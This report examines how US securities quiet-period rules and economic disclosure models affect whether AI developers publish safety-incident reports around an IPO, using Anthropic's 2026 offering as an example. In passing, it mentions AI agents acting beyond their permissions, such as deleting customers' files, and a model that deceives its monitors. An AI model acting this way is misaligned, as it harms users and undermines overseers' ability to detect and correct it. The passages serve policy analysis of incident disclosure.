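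Once the registration statement is effective, the company may use other written sales material if the final prospectus comes with it or before it. For 25 days after a first offering on a stock exchange, dealers who sell the shares must still provide the prospectus. For Anthropic, this period ends in mid-December 2026. Companies tend to stay quiet until it is over, but a company that has a serious incident during this period may need to publish a supplement, because people are still relying on the prospectus when they buy shares.

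Section 5's restrictions matter for anything a developer publishes about an incident outside the registration statement, such as a blog post, a system card, an interview or an email to customers. They never stop a company from describing an incident in the statement itself, and they don't affect a confidential report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which doesn't go to investors.

### Which exceptions would cover an incident report

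Rule 135 (*Notice of proposed registered offerings* in the Code of Federal Regulations) lets a company announce that it plans an offering. The announcement may contain only the items the rule lists, including the company's name, the type and amount of shares, the expected timing and the purpose of the sale. It cannot name the underwriters or include an incident report. The rule also allows corrections, but only of published mistakes about the offering. Anthropic used this rule to announce its confidential draft. In its notice, the company said little more than that it had submitted the draft, that the offering would depend on market conditions, and that it had not set a price.

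Rule 163A restricts content much less. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations, a communication more than 30 days before the filing is not an illegal offer if it doesn't mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to stop it from spreading further during those 30 days. The SEC does not expect companies to remove old material from their websites, provided they date it, label it as historical and don't use it to sell shares. An unplanned incident report easily qualifies under the rule if the incident happens early enough. The 30 days count back from the public filing, so a company can still use the rule while SEC staff review its confidential draft.

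For an incident in the last month before filing, the most useful exception is Rule 169. It covers factual information about a company's business or products, on four conditions in the Code of Federal Regulations that bear on an AI developer:

- The company has released this type of information before in the ordinary course of business.
- The timing, manner and form are consistent with its earlier releases.
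- The information is meant for people such as customers and suppliers, and not for investors as such.
- It comes from the employees who have usually provided it.

An incident report can meet these conditions even though incidents happen irregularly. When the SEC explained the "regularly released" condition, which it also uses in a companion rule for listed companies, it said that one earlier release could be enough. For irregular releases, it looks at the event that prompted them. For example, a company that launches products only occasionally may still advertise a launch during an offering if it has advertised launches before. By the same logic, a developer that has reported one unauthorized action by an agent should be able to report a similar one. Investors may also read the report, as long as the company wrote it for someone else.

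Suppose two developers plan to file publicly on June 30, and on June 10 each finds that an agent has deleted customers' files. The first has published three incident reports on its research blog over the past two years, so its safety team can publish a fourth in the same format on June 12 and rely on Rule 169. The second has never published one, so it can't rely on Rule 169. If it publishes on June 12, it can use Rule 163A only by postponing its filing to July 13. The cautious choice is to say nothing publicly until June 30 and then describe the incident in the registration statement. Its customers would then wait 18 days longer than the first developer's to learn of a fault that might affect them.

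The second developer could also argue that its report is not an offer. The exceptions are optional safe harbors, and the SEC says that falling outside one does not create a presumption of guilt. But if a court rejected that argument, the developer might have to buy back its shares, and it gains little commercially from publishing early. A developer that hopes to go public in a year or two therefore has a good reason to start publishing incident reports now.

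Rule 169 wouldn't protect even the first developer's forecasts, because, like the safe harbor for forward-looking statements, it doesn't cover forecasts in an initial public offering. The developer would also lose the rule's protection if the report mentioned the offering, or if the developer's chief executive presented the findings on a financial news program when its engineers had always reported them in writing.

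After the public filing, a company can use a free writing prospectus, which is a written offer outside the formal prospectus and can be almost any document. It may include information that the registration statement lacks, but may not conflict with it. The company generally has to file the document with the SEC and add a notice telling readers where to find the formal prospectus. In a first offering, readers must also receive the latest formal prospectus with or before the document, though a link is enough if the document is electronic. That prospectus must include an estimated price range. Anthropic had not set a range when it filed publicly on October 26 (Anthropic, 2026), so it could not have used a free writing prospectus until it did.

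A company could publish an unplanned incident report while going public, but it would have to treat the report as sales material. Buyers could sue over material errors in it under Section 12(a)(2) of the Securities Act without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If the prospectus described the same risk as hypothetical, the company would need to revise the prospectus anyway. It would often be simpler to disclose the incident in the prospectus from the start.

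### Confidential drafts

A company can prepare much of its disclosure in private. The JOBS Act of 2012 let smaller companies submit draft registration statements confidentially. Securities Law Blog's *SEC Proposes Simplification Of Filer Status Categories* lists this among several changes that eased concerns about gun-jumping. In 2017, SEC staff extended confidential submission to companies of any size. The company must publish its registration statement at least 15 days before its road show begins.

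Anthropic's draft was confidential for almost five months. During such a period, a developer can write a risk factor about an incident, receive comments from SEC staff and rewrite it several times before the public sees it. This probably improves the final wording, since staff can ask for facts that the company left out. But the public may first learn of an incident months after the company described it to the SEC. The company must eventually publish its earlier drafts too, so researchers can compare them to see when an incident first appeared and how its description changed.

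Some investors may learn of an incident before the public does. Since 2019 the SEC has let all companies sound out large institutional investors before and after filing, a practice called testing the waters. Regulation FD, which limits selective disclosure by listed companies, doesn't yet apply. A developer could discuss an incident with a pension fund in a private meeting while its lawyers advised against posting publicly about it.

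### What the SEC required of Salesforce, Google and Groupon

The software company Salesforce had planned to go public on May 13, 2004. Four days earlier, the *New York Times* ran an article for which Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, had spent a day with a reporter. *Renewed Gun-Jumping with the Return* (2004), a post on a blog for securities lawyers, reports that Benioff told the newspaper the SEC barred him from hyping the offering, then discussed the software business and his competitors. The company and SEC staff agreed to delay the sale for a "cooling-off" period to let the article's effect on investors fade. Salesforce also warned in its prospectus that it might have to buy back shares for up to a year. CRN's *Google Playboy Article May Raise Concerns* reported that Salesforce completed the offering six weeks after the article appeared.

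Google's founders gave an interview to *Playboy* on April 22, 2004, a week before the company filed its registration statement. The magazine published it in August, just as bidding for the shares began. Google denied any violation but added the full interview to its prospectus as an appendix, along with a new risk factor that corrected three errors, and the sale went ahead without delay. One error was the article's claim that Google had about 1,000 employees, when it had 2,292, according to CNN/Money's *SEC won't delay Google IPO* (2004). The SEC reportedly insisted on including the whole interview. *Google to Playboy* (2004), from the same lawyers' blog, noted that SEC staff had previously asked companies to include only statements that could affect an investment decision.

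The 2005 reforms would make a case like Google's easier to handle. A company that has filed a prospectus with a price range may now treat an independent news article as a free writing prospectus. It has four business days after learning of publication to file the article or an interview transcript, and it can add corrections. Rule 163A, however, would not have covered an interview given a week before filing.

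Of the three companies, Groupon, an online seller of discount vouchers, is the closest to an AI company facing questions about an incident. In August 2011, after Groupon had filed for its offering, critics were attacking its business model and accounting. Chief executive Andrew Mason sent employees a long email defending the business, and it leaked. SEC staff asked for a legal analysis of whether the email violated Section 5. Groupon replied that the email was meant only to improve morale, which the criticism had damaged. The staff still told Groupon to attach an unedited copy to the prospectus so that investors could see the full context. Groupon attached the email with one expletive altered and, in a new risk factor, told investors not to rely on it.

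An executive at an AI company who emails all staff that reports of an incident are exaggerated and that the company's safeguards work well would run the same risk. A short factual notice to the engineers who need to fix the fault would be much safer.

In all three cases, executives had praised or defended their companies, and none had announced a safety problem. Brian Lane, a former director of the SEC division that reviews offerings, told Business Recorder that "hyping is what delays the offer". The SEC's main remedy was more information for investors, though Salesforce's offering was also delayed. If the SEC treated an incident report the same way, the company would have to copy the report into its prospectus, where a material incident should be disclosed anyway. A delay could still cost the company money, because share prices may fall while it waits.

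### Whether the quiet period keeps safety information from the public

Lawyers' advice is often stricter than the rules. Internet News' *Salesforce.com Hits Bump on Road to IPO* explained that the limits on interviews were unclear, so most companies refused all interviews. According to destinationCRM's *Salesforce.com's Public Offering Stalled*, Salesforce cited the quiet period in declining to comment on any reports about the company, including one about an apparent private share sale by Benioff that was missing from the offering documents. An executive who would rather not discuss an incident can give the same reason, and a journalist can't easily tell whether the lawyers required the silence.

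The best statistical evidence that the rules suppress information comes from companies that were already listed. *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry* (Shroff, Sun, White and Zhang, 2013) studied share offerings before and after the 2005 reforms. Companies disclosed significantly more ahead of their offerings once the SEC had relaxed the restrictions. The extra disclosure was associated with a smaller information gap between companies and investors and a lower cost of raising money. This suggests that the old rules held back useful information. But the reforms gave listed companies more freedom than first-time sellers, so the effect on a company like Anthropic may have been smaller.

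Restrictions on offers also have a reasonable purpose. *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings* (Lang and Lundholm, 2000) compared a few dozen listed companies that sold new shares with similar companies that didn't. The sellers began to disclose much more about six months before the offering, mainly in the categories where they had most discretion. Among those that increased disclosure sharply, share prices rose before the offering was announced, dropped at the announcement, and kept falling afterwards. Lang and Lundholm suspected these companies of hyping their shares. Among sellers that had disclosed at a steady rate, prices fell only slightly at the announcement. Investors therefore seem to share the SEC's preference for established habits, and they might well be suspicious of a developer that began publishing safety reports just before selling shares.

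Fear of lawsuits can lead companies to disclose more. Hanley and Hoberg (2012), in *Litigation Risk, Strategic Disclosure and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings*, analyzed the wording of successive versions of prospectuses. They found that companies could protect themselves by disclosing more as they revised the document or by selling the shares for less than the market would pay. Underpricing helps because damages under Section 11 depend on the share price falling below the offering price. Stronger disclosure was associated with fewer lawsuits of every kind, while underpricing was associated only with fewer Section 11 suits. An AI developer that learns of an incident midway through its offering therefore has a financial reason to add it to the prospectus, though it could also describe the incident vaguely and accept a lower price.

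None of these studies measured safety information, and there is no public record of an AI developer withholding an incident report because of Section 5. The lack of a record is weak evidence that this hasn't happened, because a company that withheld a report would seldom explain why. But at least one company has published such a report during the quiet period. Anthropic did so on October 9, 2026, 17 days before its public filing, which was too late for Rule 163A to cover it. Anthropic also made safety part of its sales pitch, with a chapter called "Frontier and safety research" in the road show video on its public offering site.

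The SEC may loosen the rules further. Its chair, Paul Atkins, said in May 2026 that he would welcome changes to the gun-jumping rules, which the agency had not updated in more than 20 years, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). A separate proposal that month would let nearly every listed company use a faster form of registration for later share sales (Dunshee, 2026), but it would not help a developer that finds an incident just before its first offering.

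## Economic models of when companies withhold bad news

Securities law lets a listed developer stay silent about many incidents, at least until its next report is due, and safety law often does too. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI systems that act outside their limits, concludes that nearly every incident it examines appears to fall outside California's definition of a critical safety incident. Whether a company stays silent when the law allows it depends partly on what investors would conclude from its silence. Economists have studied this question since about 1980, mostly with small mathematical models in which a manager knows something that investors don't and wants the highest possible share price. The simplest model predicts that the manager can't hide anything, while later models explain why companies often withhold information anyway.

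### Why silence can fail

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller whose closed boxes hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may not lie, but may say nothing or give a vague answer such as "at least three". Buyers know that the seller has counted. A seller with even one apple in a box would earn more by saying so than by saying nothing, so buyers who hear nothing assume that the box is empty. Buyers who hear "at least six" assume six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven", so the seller gains nothing by withholding the exact number.

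Economists call this process unraveling, because the silent group loses its best members first. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides by Smith, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent ones average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by revealing theirs, which lowers the silent average to 2.45, and so on down to 2.0. By the same logic, a developer that has had a minor incident would announce it to show that it isn't hiding a major one.

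Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman and a buyer, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". He also noted that the buyer must be able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know". This assumption fits AI developers badly because an investor has no easy way to confirm that a company's agents did nothing else outside their limits. A developer that searched carefully and found nothing therefore struggles to distinguish itself from one that found something and kept quiet.

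Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to look at only some of the evidence. The salesman shows the most favorable results, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If a system card reported 20 of a developer's 200 safety tests, an investor could read it this way only if they knew there were 200.

Unraveling also depends on an audience that notices when a company hasn't disclosed something. In Daughety and Reinganum's *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, even a small fraction of customers who always assume that a product is safe weakens the incentive to disclose. Some of the small investors who bought shares in Anthropic's offering may have been similarly trusting, though professional investors probably have more influence on the share price.

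### When disclosure is costly

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unraveling stops early if disclosure costs something. In the version that Smith teaches, a company pays a fixed cost c to disclose, so it speaks only if its value exceeds the price of a silent company by at least c. For a company exactly at the threshold T, the two options are equally good:

T − c = average value of companies below T

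If company values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average value below the disclosure threshold T is T/2, so T = 2c, where c is the cost of disclosure. At a cost of 0.05, every company worth less than 0.10 stays silent, and investors pay the average value of 0.05 for each of them. At a cost of 0.5 or more, no company discloses.

AI developers have several such costs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that disclosing details of safeguards could expose security weaknesses, and that developers may not want to publish test results suggesting the safeguards are inadequate. Verrecchia's model assumes the same cost for every company, an assumption that Smith says is commonly criticized. For AI incidents, the cost probably rises with severity, because a full account of a serious failure is more useful to attackers and shareholders' lawyers than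 an account of a trivial one.

The cost of disclosure can also be negative. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) treats this cost as random and known only to the company, and shows that investors' uncertainty about it can lead companies to volunteer bad news systematically. For example, a developer whose customers have already noticed a fault may gain more from explaining it promptly than it loses from a lower share price. Smith adds that managers may want a reputation for frankness or fear being sued for a late announcement. He cites estimates indicating that the standard models can't explain how often managers forecast bad results.

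### When investors don't know what the company knows

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't harm the business. In his model, investors don't know whether the manager has information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988) extended the idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

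Suppose that companies' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that each manager has a probability p of knowing the company's value. A manager who knows it discloses any value above a threshold t and stays silent otherwise. The silent companies then consist of two groups:

- Companies whose managers know nothing make up a fraction 1 − p of all companies and are worth 1/2 on average.
- Companies whose managers are hiding a value below t make up a fraction pt and are worth t/2 on average.

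Investors can't tell the groups apart, so they pay the overall average for any silent company:

silent price = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A manager whose company is worth exactly t must do equally well by speaking or staying silent, so the silent price equals t. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

Its positive solution is:

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

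If p = 0.75, t = (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75 = 1/3. If p = 0.96, t = (0.2 − 0.04)/0.96 = 1/6. As p approaches 1, the threshold approaches zero, giving Grossman's result. The table applies the formula to 1,200 companies.

| Probability that the manager knows (p) | Threshold and silent price (t) | Managers who know nothing | Managers who know and stay silent | Managers who disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 4/9 | 768 | 192 | 240 |
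| 0.75 | 1/3 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| 0.96 | 1/6 | 48 | 192 | 960 |

At p = 0.75, half of the silent companies are withholding bad news. A company worth 0.05 can sell its shares at 0.33 because investors think it might be an average company that doesn't know its own value. This lowers the share price of the companies that don't know, which also sell at 0.33 even though they are worth 0.50 on average.

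Better monitoring increases concealment at first. As p rises from 0.36 to 0.75, the number of managers hiding bad news grows from 192 to 300 because more of them have bad news to hide. Concealment falls only once investors are fairly confident that a silent company has information. The public still learns more throughout, because the number of companies that disclose rises from 240 to 600, and then to 960 as p rises further.

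For an AI developer, p is the probability that it has detected what its models did. Investors have good reason to think p is well below 1. According to *Deviant Machines*, Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed one of four incidents, and its monitoring doesn't cover all internal use. Because even a company that searches can miss an incident, one that barely searches can plausibly claim ignorance. It may even gain by being vague about how much of its agents' activity it monitors, because investors could use a clear answer to interpret its silence.

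Outsiders can weaken this protection by finding out whether the company has information, even if they don't learn what it is. In another of Dye's models, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, the threshold for withholding falls as investors become more likely to know this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an arrangement that could do this, in which outside evaluators would announce that they had reviewed a developer, with the purpose and dates, but publish no findings. The paper objects that the public would learn nothing about the findings. Dye's reasoning suggests that investors could learn something from a developer's silence, because a developer with a favorable review would want to publish it. But if the evaluators' contract kept all findings secret, investors couldn't infer from silence that the review was bad.

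Investors can also ask a company about incidents directly. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that a right to stay silent is worth little if a seller must truthfully answer whether an investigation produced bad news. A listed company may decline to answer an analyst's question but may not lie. If it answers only in quarters without incidents, analysts will soon learn that declining signals an incident. To avoid this, it has to decline every time, which also keeps good news from investors.

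Heavier penalties for withholding information may not lead to more disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, modeled a seller who owes buyers damages if caught withholding. The seller disclosed less often as the damages or the chance of being caught increased. A likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. Investors who can sue over a misleading prospectus are in a similar position. A fine paid to the state shouldn't have this effect, because the buyers don't receive it.

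### When companies choose to announce

A company that withholds information can still disclose it later. In *Endogenous information flows and the clustering of announcements*, Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011) modeled a company that may receive information at some point, while investors don't know whether or when. They found that bad news about the market can trigger immediate disclosure, while good news about the market slows disclosure.

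Suppose a developer's shares trade at $100, and it knows of a small incident that would bring them down to $92, so it says nothing. Then a competitor's agents cause a serious failure, and investors who fear that other developers have the same fault mark the silent company down to $85. If it can now show that its own incident was minor, the price might recover to $90, so it announces the same day. Several developers may therefore report incidents in the same week that happened months apart. Acharya and colleagues found this clustering only for bad news, and only if companies could have disclosed before the outside news arrived.

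Jung and Kwon suggest that when managers respond to outside bad news by releasing information that shows things are less bad than feared, investors can infer that the managers had been withholding information. An executive who reassures the market this way may have to explain when the company first knew.

Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Not Only What But Also When*, found a less obvious reason to wait. Suppose a developer may receive two findings, one about its agents' behavior and one about its security, each in March or June. By the end of June it has published only the finding about its agents. In their model, the June share price is at least as high if the developer published this finding in June as it would be had the same finding come out in March, although one would expect investors to reward the earlier report.

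The explanation is that investors use the developer's silence in March to judge its missing security finding. The developer would have released any reasonably good finding it had then, so investors can rule out findings that were good enough to publish alone in March but not good enough to add in June. Those findings are all worse than the average investors expect in June, so ruling them out raises that average. It also makes it more likely that the developer has no security finding at all. The model leaves out reporting deadlines and harm to customers during the wait.

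Evidence about AI systems also goes out of date. In *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), the owner of dated bad evidence discloses it only when it is too old to lower anyone's opinion of the present. The owner of undated good evidence may also disclose it late, so that it looks recent. Developers replace their models every few months, so a failure in March may seem to have little bearing on the model they sell in October. A developer that waits until then can publish an accurate, dated report with little effect on its share price, but customers will have used the faulty model for most of its life.

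### Whether compulsory disclosure discourages investigation

The models so far assume that managers receive information without looking for it. But to find many AI incidents, developers have to search logs and pay for tests, and a rule that forces them to publish the results can discourage them from looking.

Suppose a product is worth 100 if it is sound and 60 if it is flawed, the chance of a flaw is 25%, and a test that reveals the flaw costs 1. Under compulsory disclosure, buyers know that a company with nothing to report hasn't tested, so they pay the average value:

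without the test: 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 = 90

with the test: 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 − 1 = 89

The company tests its product under voluntary disclosure but not under mandatory disclosure. If no company tested, buyers would pay 90 for a product whose seller said nothing. A company that secretly tested could sell for 100 if the product was sound and otherwise stay silent and get 90, for an expected 96.5 after paying for the test. Every company would therefore test, and buyers would learn to treat silence as proof of a flaw and pay only 60. Each company would then expect 89 after paying for the test, but would keep testing because it would get only 60 if it stopped.

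All that testing would be wasteful because it wouldn't change the products. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguished this kind of foreknowledge from information that can raise an asset's value. He concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that sellers should have to disclose what they know.

If a repair costing 10 would restore the company's full value, testing under compulsory disclosure gives 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × (100 − 10) − 1 = 96.5, compared with 90 without testing. Testing is worthwhile as long as the repair costs less than 36. A developer can often fix mistakes in an agent's permissions at low cost, so a disclosure rule should do little to discourage it from looking for them. Retraining a model that deceives its monitors may cost far more and may not work. Compulsory disclosure is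 therefore most likely to discourage searches for the flaws that are hardest to fix, which may include the most dangerous ones.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied companies that differ in how much it costs them to investigate their products' risks. Under voluntary disclosure, some companies don't investigate, so those with bad results can hide among them, as in Dye's model. Information is worth more to a company under this rule because the company can withhold bad results and use good ones to escape suspicion. More companies therefore investigate, and customers hear more good news. Under compulsory disclosure, fewer companies investigate, but customers learn everything those companies find. They showed that either rule can be better for society.

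They also noted that this problem would disappear if the government could control how much companies investigate. It does this to a limited extent for a few products. U.S. bicycle makers, for example, must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Regulators know much less about which tests an AI developer should run.

Bar-Gill and Porat considered sellers who already suspect a problem, such as a homeowner who thinks there may be water under the house. When an investigation could lead to repairs, compulsory disclosure makes the wrong owners investigate. Owners who suspect water avoid hiring surveyors so that buyers will assume their houses are ordinary, while owners of good houses hire them to prove the quality. Compulsory disclosure still did better than voluntary disclosure in their basic model, but not always when they added factors such as repairs before the sale. Engineers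 at an AI company who see strange entries in an agent's logs are in the same position as the homeowner who suspects water, and their managers may prefer not to pay for a closer look.

Liability can have a similar effect. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, reports evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. One possible remedy is to legally protect companies that report their own incidents. These models also leave out some of developers' reasons to investigate. For example, an agent that deletes customers' files will probably do it again until someone finds the cause.

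### Harm to people who hold no shares

In all these models, news is bad only if it lowers what buyers or investors would pay. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the harm falls on customers, who pay less for a dangerous product. Many of the worst AI incidents would instead hurt people who had never dealt with the company.

Suppose the flaw in the worked example costs 38 to repair and also does 200 of harm to outsiders who can't sue. Testing and repairing would leave the company with 89.5, which is 0.5 less than if it had never tested. The expected gain to society would be 0.25 × (40 + 200 − 38) − 1 = 49.5. A rule requiring the company to tell investors about the flaw would not make testing profitable.

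Strict liability, under which a company pays for all the harm it causes, would correct this if the company could afford to pay. Polinsky and Shavell found that compulsory and voluntary disclosure then lead to the same result, because customers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk, although full compensation is impossible for people who are killed.

Investor pressure to disclose is also weakest for near misses that threaten people outside the company. If an agent comes close to releasing a dangerous pathogen's design and the company expects no loss as a result, investors who knew about it would pay the same for the shares. The company gains nothing by announcing the near miss, and in Verrecchia's model even a tiny disclosure cost would keep it silent.

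## Studies of when listed companies release bad news

The models predict that companies hold back bad news when investors can't tell whether they have any, and that they pick a favorable time when they do announce it. Researchers have tested these predictions on hundreds of thousands of announcements by listed companies. Most of the announcements concern quarterly earnings, because every listed company publishes them and analysts' forecasts show what investors expected. Fewer studies cover unscheduled events, such as a cancelled contract or a change of auditor, which are more like an AI safety incident.

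### What share prices can show

An abnormal return is the part of a share-price move that general market movements don't explain. Researchers first estimate how strongly a company's shares usually respond to the market, a number called beta (β), and then subtract the expected move from the actual one:

abnormal return = company's return − β × market return

If a developer with a β of 1.5 falls 8% on a day when the market falls 2%, its abnormal return is −8% − 1.5 × (−2%) = −5%. DellaVigna and Pollet (2008), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, estimated β from each company's returns between 300 and 46 days before an announcement, so that the news couldn't affect the estimate. Anthropic won't have 300 trading days of share prices until early 2028. Until then, anyone studying its incidents will need a cruder method, such as subtracting the market's return.

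An abnormal return measures how much investors changed their view of a company's value and does not measure harm to anyone else. It combines everything investors learned about the company that day, so researchers cannot separate the effect of an incident report from that of a new model released at the same time. If word of an incident has already leaked, the return on announcement day will understate investors' full reaction to it.

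Modest effects are also hard to detect. An incident with an expected cost of $1 billion would cost a company worth $1 trillion 0.1% of its value. If the company's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the effect of one such incident is undetectable. Averaging over N similar incidents reduces the noise to 2/√N points, so making the effect twice the noise requires 2 × 2/√N = 0.1, or N = 1,600.

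Above all, share prices don't show when a company learned its bad news. Researchers who study delay have to infer it from other patterns.

### Whether companies delay bad news

Suppose two companies each learn something that changes their value by 6%. One has good news and hints at it early, so its shares rise 4% in the weeks before the announcement and 2% on the day. The other has bad news and says nothing until it has to, so its shares fall the full 6% on the day it announces. If companies generally behave this way, share prices should move more when companies announce bad news than when they announce good news.

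Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, found this asymmetry and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news. They studied dividend changes and managers' forecasts, according to *The Effect of News*, a review of their paper. Their test assumes that the good and bad news would have had similar effects if companies had released both promptly. That may be wrong for dividends. Companies are reluctant to cut them, so a cut may reveal more than an increase.

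A different method gives a similar result. If managers volunteer good news and withhold bad news, compulsory earnings reports should contain relatively more information for investors in bad quarters. *Voluntary Disclosure Incentives and Earnings Informativeness* found that they do, and that the difference was larger when managers hadn't volunteered the news. But the study identified bad quarters by their share returns, so it misses bad news that never reached investors.

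Bao, Kim, Mian and Su (2019) tried to identify bad news before companies announced it by using short interest, the quantity of a company's shares that traders have borrowed and sold in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. They treated short interest that ordinary factors couldn't explain as a sign that managers had bad news. *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* applies the same measure and explains the reasoning, which is that short sellers and managers know many of the same things. Bao and colleagues found that companies with more unexplained short interest disclosed less bad news in their earnings guidance and 8-K filings. This tendency was weaker where the risk of lawsuits was high and stronger where managers had more reason to support the share price.

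This measure depends on short sellers finding out about the bad news. They might learn that a developer's customers are leaving, but probably not that an engineer stopped an AI agent from deleting a hospital's records. Studies that use it are therefore likely to overlook the near misses that a company could hide most easily.

More short selling does not necessarily lead companies to release more bad news. *Short sellers and corporate disclosure* used an experiment in which the SEC made short selling easier for a pilot group of companies. The pilot companies issued more good-news forecasts than other companies, but no more bad-news ones. They also became more likely to release a bad forecast together with good earnings.

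Companies may have a particular reason to delay bad news before they sell new shares. Swedroe's *More On The Bad News Delay* describes a 2016 study of share sales by already listed companies, in which Boehme, Fotak and May concluded that companies tend to accumulate bad news for an extended period and that their shares fall when it emerges. But a company may also raise money because its prospects are uncertain, and the shares of such companies crash more often even if the companies hide nothing.

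### Whether lawsuits bring bad news out sooner

Douglas Skinner, an accounting researcher, argued in 1994 that the threat of lawsuits pushes managers to release bad news early. He studied 93 Nasdaq companies from 1981 to 1990. Of those facing large negative earnings news, 25% warned investors before the scheduled announcement, compared with 6% of those facing large positive news.

Early warnings can reduce damages. If a company's undisclosed problem inflates its share price by $8, and investors buy and keep 5 million shares a day, each further day of silence adds $40 million to the losses they might sue over.

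Two details help reconcile Skinner's result with Kothari's. Three quarters of the companies with large bad news gave no warning, and those that did were disclosing news that their compulsory earnings reports would have revealed within weeks anyway. A company with an AI incident, by contrast, may hope that the incident never becomes public.

It is harder to establish whether a warning prevents a lawsuit. In *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits* (1997), Skinner found that companies made voluntary disclosures more often in quarters that led to lawsuits than in other quarters. Very bad news makes both a warning and a lawsuit more likely, so he adjusted for investors' estimated losses. He then found some evidence that earlier disclosure led to smaller settlements.

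Other researchers reported a far larger effect. According to IR Impact's *IR Papers* (2011), companies that waited until the last few weeks of a quarter to say they would miss analysts' forecasts were 45 times more likely to face lawsuits than those that said so in the first few weeks. Dain Donelson, one of the researchers, acknowledged that they couldn't observe when each company got the news. Some of the late companies may have had worse problems that developed later, so the figure isn't a reliable measure of the benefit of speaking earlier.

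Companies seem to respond differently to being sued than to fearing a suit. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) compared companies' disclosures before and after 827 shareholder class actions filed between 1996 and 2005. The companies gave investors less information afterwards, apparently to avoid making statements that could be used against them. But companies that get sued are not typical. Some may have disclosed an unusual amount beforehand, and some may have had less to forecast once their business had deteriorated.

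Changes in the law offer a better test, because they alter the risk of lawsuits for many companies whatever those companies have done. Two studies that used them reached opposite results:

- Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, studied three legal events that raised or lowered the risk for some companies but not others. Companies issued more earnings forecasts when their risk rose and fewer when it fell, mainly because of forecasts containing bad news.
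- Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, studied state laws that made derivative suits harder to bring. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. Companies then issued more forecasts and more voluntary 8-Ks, so less risk led to more disclosure.

The type of lawsuit may explain the difference. Investors who bought at an inflated price can sue over the period of silence, so disclosing early reduces their claim. In a derivative suit, disclosure may mostly give plaintiffs evidence of what directors did wrong.

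All of this evidence predates the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on pure omissions in *Macquarie*. Skinner thought fear of lawsuits was driving managers to disclose bad news, but companies may now find it easier to avoid those lawsuits by saying nothing on the subject. Researchers will need several years of data to find out whether companies have responded to the ruling.

### Fridays, evenings and busy days

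Companies that can't delay bad news for long may still choose the day and hour they release it. Patell and Wolfson reported in 1982 that companies tended to release bad earnings news after trading had closed, and other researchers later found that earnings announced on Fridays were worse than those announced on other days. The popular explanation is that investors pay less attention in the evening and before a weekend.

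DellaVigna and Pollet tested this explanation with 143,583 earnings announcements from 1995 to mid-2006, 8,166 of them on Fridays. They compared how prices responded to the best and worst earnings surprises. The immediate response, on the day of the announcement and the next trading day, was 15% smaller for Friday announcements. The delayed response, up to the 75th day, was 70% larger. About 60% of the total response was delayed for Friday announcements, compared with 40% for other days. Trading volume was also 8% lower for Friday announcements.

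On these figures, announcing bad news on a Friday delays part of the fall in the share price but doesn't prevent it. The delay helps only executives who plan to sell before the rest of the fall, such as in the next week. An earlier version of the paper, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements* (2005), reported that Friday announcements were 45% more likely to contain a negative surprise.

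deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015), in *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, doubted that price reactions reveal attention, since computer programs do most of the trading and don't look forward to weekends. They measured attention more directly for 120,165 announcements from 2000 to 2011. The table shows how it changed after trading hours and on the days when the most companies reported.

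| Measure of attention | After trading hours | Busiest reporting days |
|---|---|---|
| News articles about the earnings | 7% lower | 12% lower |
| Speed at which analysts updated forecasts | 7% lower | 4% lower |
| Downloads of the company's 8-Ks | 19% lower | 30% lower |
| Google searches | No change | 2% lower |

Attention was generally no different on Fridays than on other weekdays, but earnings surprises were much worse on Fridays, after hours and on busy days. deHaan and colleagues concluded that managers either misjudge how closely people watch on Fridays or choose Fridays for some other reason. Investors may have noticed the pattern, because share prices fell when companies merely scheduled an announcement for a Friday.

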